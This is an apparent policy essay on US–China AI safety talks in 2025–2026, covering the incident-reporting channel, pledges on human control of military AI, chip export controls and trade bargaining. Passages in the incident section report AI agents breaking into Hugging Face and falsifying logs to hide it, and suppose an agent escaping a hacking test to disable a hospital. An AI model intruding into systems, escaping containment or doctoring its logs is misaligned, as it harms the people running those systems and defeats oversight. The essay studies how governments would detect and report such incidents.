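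The Americans came to the talks to discuss the dangers AI posed to both countries. The Chinese wanted chips, which Biden could hardly have offered because both parties in Congress supported restrictions on China and he was running for reelection. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, says Chinese leaders found the idea of losing control of AI a bit abstract and not very relevant to how they expected to use it. At the Bonn summit, foreign demands succeeded because a faction in each country already wanted the same thing. If Sullivan is right, the Americans had few such allies in Beijing in 2024.

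That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was much easier to make because no company would lose sales and neither leader needed a legislature's approval. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says its officials didn't seem interested, and the US election apparently ended the talks.

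### After Mythos

Trump's officials returned to the idea of talks in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, a senior official said the White House wanted a channel of communication but hadn't decided how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Some Americans also feared that Beijing would win concessions by arguing that it was behind, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

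The leaders set up a Board of Trade after the Beijing summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but did not agree on an AI channel until September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for the channel inside the administration. IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he called for guardrails and closer communication at the start of September.

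Officials first discussed AI during a round of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the discussion. The officials in charge of AI risk were therefore also negotiating tariffs. At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits.

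Trump refused to go further, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country with a lead of at least a year shouldn't open up its technology to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence gives him more freedom to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

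### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The meeting went ahead even though Washington had tightened the controls that China had complained about in Geneva.

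Bessent announced the main result on television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's account includes Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control, but no limits on military systems.

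Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide which actions are "major", and whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. For now, the promise requires little of either army, since both governments had already said that humans should oversee the use of weapons.

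The promise could become harder to keep in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The US military is moving in a similar direction. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Even if a president meant to keep the promise, his officers might approve whatever the machine proposed. That would be involuntary defection, and a foreign government would struggle to detect it.

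KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate regulations for safety, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Yet in Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if each country passes its own rules and no international body supervises them. But Trump hasn't proposed any rules, and Congress would probably have to pass them.

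Trump's cabinet disagrees about selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored the sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is discussing AI safety with Beijing, wants fewer of them. Supporters of the sales also lost an ally when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

Chinese leaders have reasons to keep Trump friendly. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing must stop export controls from escalating, and an analyst who expects the Democrats to demand stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January. If both are right, Beijing stood to gain from a cordial meeting even if it produced no rules.

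### What is planned for Miami

The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for November 27. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit near Miami on December 14 and 15, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

The summit probably won't produce any AI rules. The United States, as host, has reduced 16 working groups to four tracks focused on deregulation, energy and technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. It has also asked G20 members not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*. Canada wanted more emphasis on public safety. China, unlike the United States, favors a new institution. In November 2025 Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could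 set rules, as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an AI safety pact at the 2027 summit in Manchester but is likely to start with private conversations, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarizes a Politico report. Any AI agreement in Miami would therefore most likely come from the meeting between Trump and Xi, who also have to deal with a trade truce that expires on January 10.

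### Chips, tariffs and minerals

There is no public sign that either government has offered a domestic safety mandate in return for anything. Their real concessions have been on trade and fentanyl. In October 2025 China suspended for a year its new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many products. The United States suspended new port fees and an extension of its export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reports. Trump also halved a 20 percent tariff, and Xi promised to work on reducing exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. At the September summit that produced the AI channel, the leaders extended the truce by two months, and China agreed to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal.

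The same officials handled both subjects, so they could have traded concessions on coal or tariffs for concessions on AI safety, but nothing published suggests that they did. The simplest explanation is that the AI agreements required so little of either side that neither had to offer anything in return.

Tariffs and export controls are convenient bargaining concessions because leaders can often change them without new legislation, and the other side can see within weeks whether its companies are receiving the goods. A testing mandate for American developers would need Congress, and foreigners would struggle to tell how thoroughly it was enforced.

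Chip sales and testing laws also differ in value. Large sales of advanced chips would shrink the American lead far more than an American testing law would, so Beijing would offer little for such a law. If Washington traded chips for a Chinese testing law, it would give up several months of its lead for a rule that China might have good reasons to adopt anyway. A long halt in Chinese development might be worth that loss, but neither government is publicly discussing one.

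Older chips may also be losing value as something Washington can offer China in negotiations. Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy with a license, but that Chinese companies have ordered few while China develops its own. Trump says he wants to sell China only older chips. If Bessent is right about demand, Washington could not get much restraint from China in exchange for the chips it is willing to sell.

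Abiri, whose law article criticized the arms-race argument, suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That subject is closer to an exchange of mandates. The exchange of best practices for testing that Bessent expected could lead to that discussion, but it wouldn't oblige any developer to run a test.

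### Why an incident channel needs domestic law

The September agreement gives domestic rules a use that the three claims about handicaps, bargaining chips and signals don't cover. Domestic rules can inform each government of AI incidents that it may need to report to the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

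Requiring AI developers to report incidents barely slows them down, so a country has little reason to wait for its rival to pass such a law first. The law is useful because it helps a government keep a promise it already wants to keep, and it can do this without revealing anything about the government's intentions.

American rules are a weak basis for this, because the binding ones come from states such as California, which have no part in the talks. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that federal cooperation may be slow but California could try out arrangements first. The account's article on Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, also lists what the November talks might settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if someone fails to report.

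Triolo and Chan expect different thresholds for when an AI incident would call for a warning. Triolo expects a warning to be due when an AI agent gets into websites or other systems in either country without authorization. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese database but did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

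Suppose an American developer is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes from the test and disables a Chinese hospital's computers. Both thresholds would require a warning, which would have to pass through five steps.

| Step | How it could fail | Involuntary defection? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discovers what its agent did | The agent falsified its logs | Yes |
| The developer tells a federal agency | No law requires it to, and it fears lawsuits | Yes |
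| The agency decides to pass the report on | It lacks staff who can judge how serious the incident is | Yes |
| The White House sends the warning | Officials argue for days over whether it reveals a software flaw, or the president decides to hide the incident | Yes if officials cannot agree, no if the president hides it |
| Chinese officials alert the hospital and the security services | The ministry that gets the warning doesn't share it | Yes, by China |

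The first step may be harder than it looks. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to falsify logs to hide what they had done. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. A law that penalizes developers for not reporting incidents can't make them report what they don't know about. To be much use, it would also have to require monitoring good enough to catch an agent that hides its actions.

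Suppose developers tell the US government about only half of the incidents they discover, and each of the other three American steps works 90 percent of the time. When the government wants to warn Beijing, it would then succeed 36 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9). A law that raised the share of incidents developers report to 95 percent would raise the success rate to 69 percent.

The law would also affect how Beijing interprets silence. If Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that Washington would deliberately hide an incident, and they then discover the attack on the hospital themselves, the missing warning should raise their estimate to only 28 percent without the law, because warnings often fail to arrive. With the law, it should rise to 45 percent. The law would make a government that hides incidents easier to identify, but it would also make an honest one that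 failed to send a warning look more suspicious.

Failure at the last step could be the most dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, says that if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. But a warning can show the other side where a system is vulnerable, so Triolo expects the channel to last only if the governments protect the information they share.

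The agreement could help people who want a reporting law in the United States. They can now argue that without one, the president can't reliably do what he promised Xi. This is a smaller version of the linkage at Bonn. The argument should appeal even to members of Congress who oppose slowing developers down, but it won't have much effect on Republicans unless Trump makes it himself.

### Narrow win-sets or low trust?

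The talks have so far produced a channel, a dialogue and two promises about weapons. One explanation is that domestic groups in one or both countries would reject anything more, even if they were certain the other side would comply. Another is that both governments would accept more, but each expects the other to cheat.

The agreements from the US–China talks on AI required little sacrifice at home, and neither side would lose much if the other broke its word. Both explanations predict agreements like that, so these don't settle the question.

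The reasons people gave for refusing to agree to more are better evidence. Trump's stated reason for not slowing down was that America was ahead, not that China would cheat. In Geneva, Chinese officials doubted that the danger was real. Mehta described American policymakers who wanted to win the race, and such people would have little interest in even a perfectly verified slowdown. These reasons suggest narrow win-sets. Sullivan's remark that the Chinese see American proposals as traps suggests distrust instead, as do American suspicions that China is hiding its real ambitions. But officials may not give their true reasons in public, and it is more attractive for a president to say "we're winning" than "they might fool us".

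Changes over time also favor the win-set explanation. Trump's officials lost interest in the dialogue when they took office and returned to it after Mythos. The preceding year of trade conflict can't have made the governments trust each other more, but the officials' view of how dangerous AI was had changed. The trade deals show that governments that distrust each other can still exchange valuable things when each can see what it is getting and retaliate quickly. However, Trump and Xi also became noticeably friendlier during 2026, so growing trust between them may explain part of the progress.

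The explanations overlap, because senators who expect China to cheat may reject a treaty they would otherwise support. Export controls are a further complication, because China might accept stricter limits on AI in return for advanced chips, and Washington might refuse that deal however much it trusted Beijing.

An offer that was politically difficult at home but easy to check would help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose each government proposed that its developers wait 60 days before releasing a powerful model and publish the test results. Anyone could see whether a Chinese company had released a model early. If both governments refused, distrust could hardly be the main reason. If they accepted but wouldn't share how they test for dangerous capabilities, distrust would be the better explanation, because sharing those methods would be politically easy at home but could help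 a rival. Records of what each side's negotiators were allowed to offer would be more direct evidence, but governments rarely publish them during talks.

The incident channel could provide evidence sooner. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could become a foundation for more cooperation. That makes sense if distrust is the obstacle, because each timely warning gives the other side a reason to rely on the next promise. If the two governments exchanged reliable warnings for a year or two and still refused to discuss any limits on their developers, the obstacle would more likely be what their domestic groups will accept.
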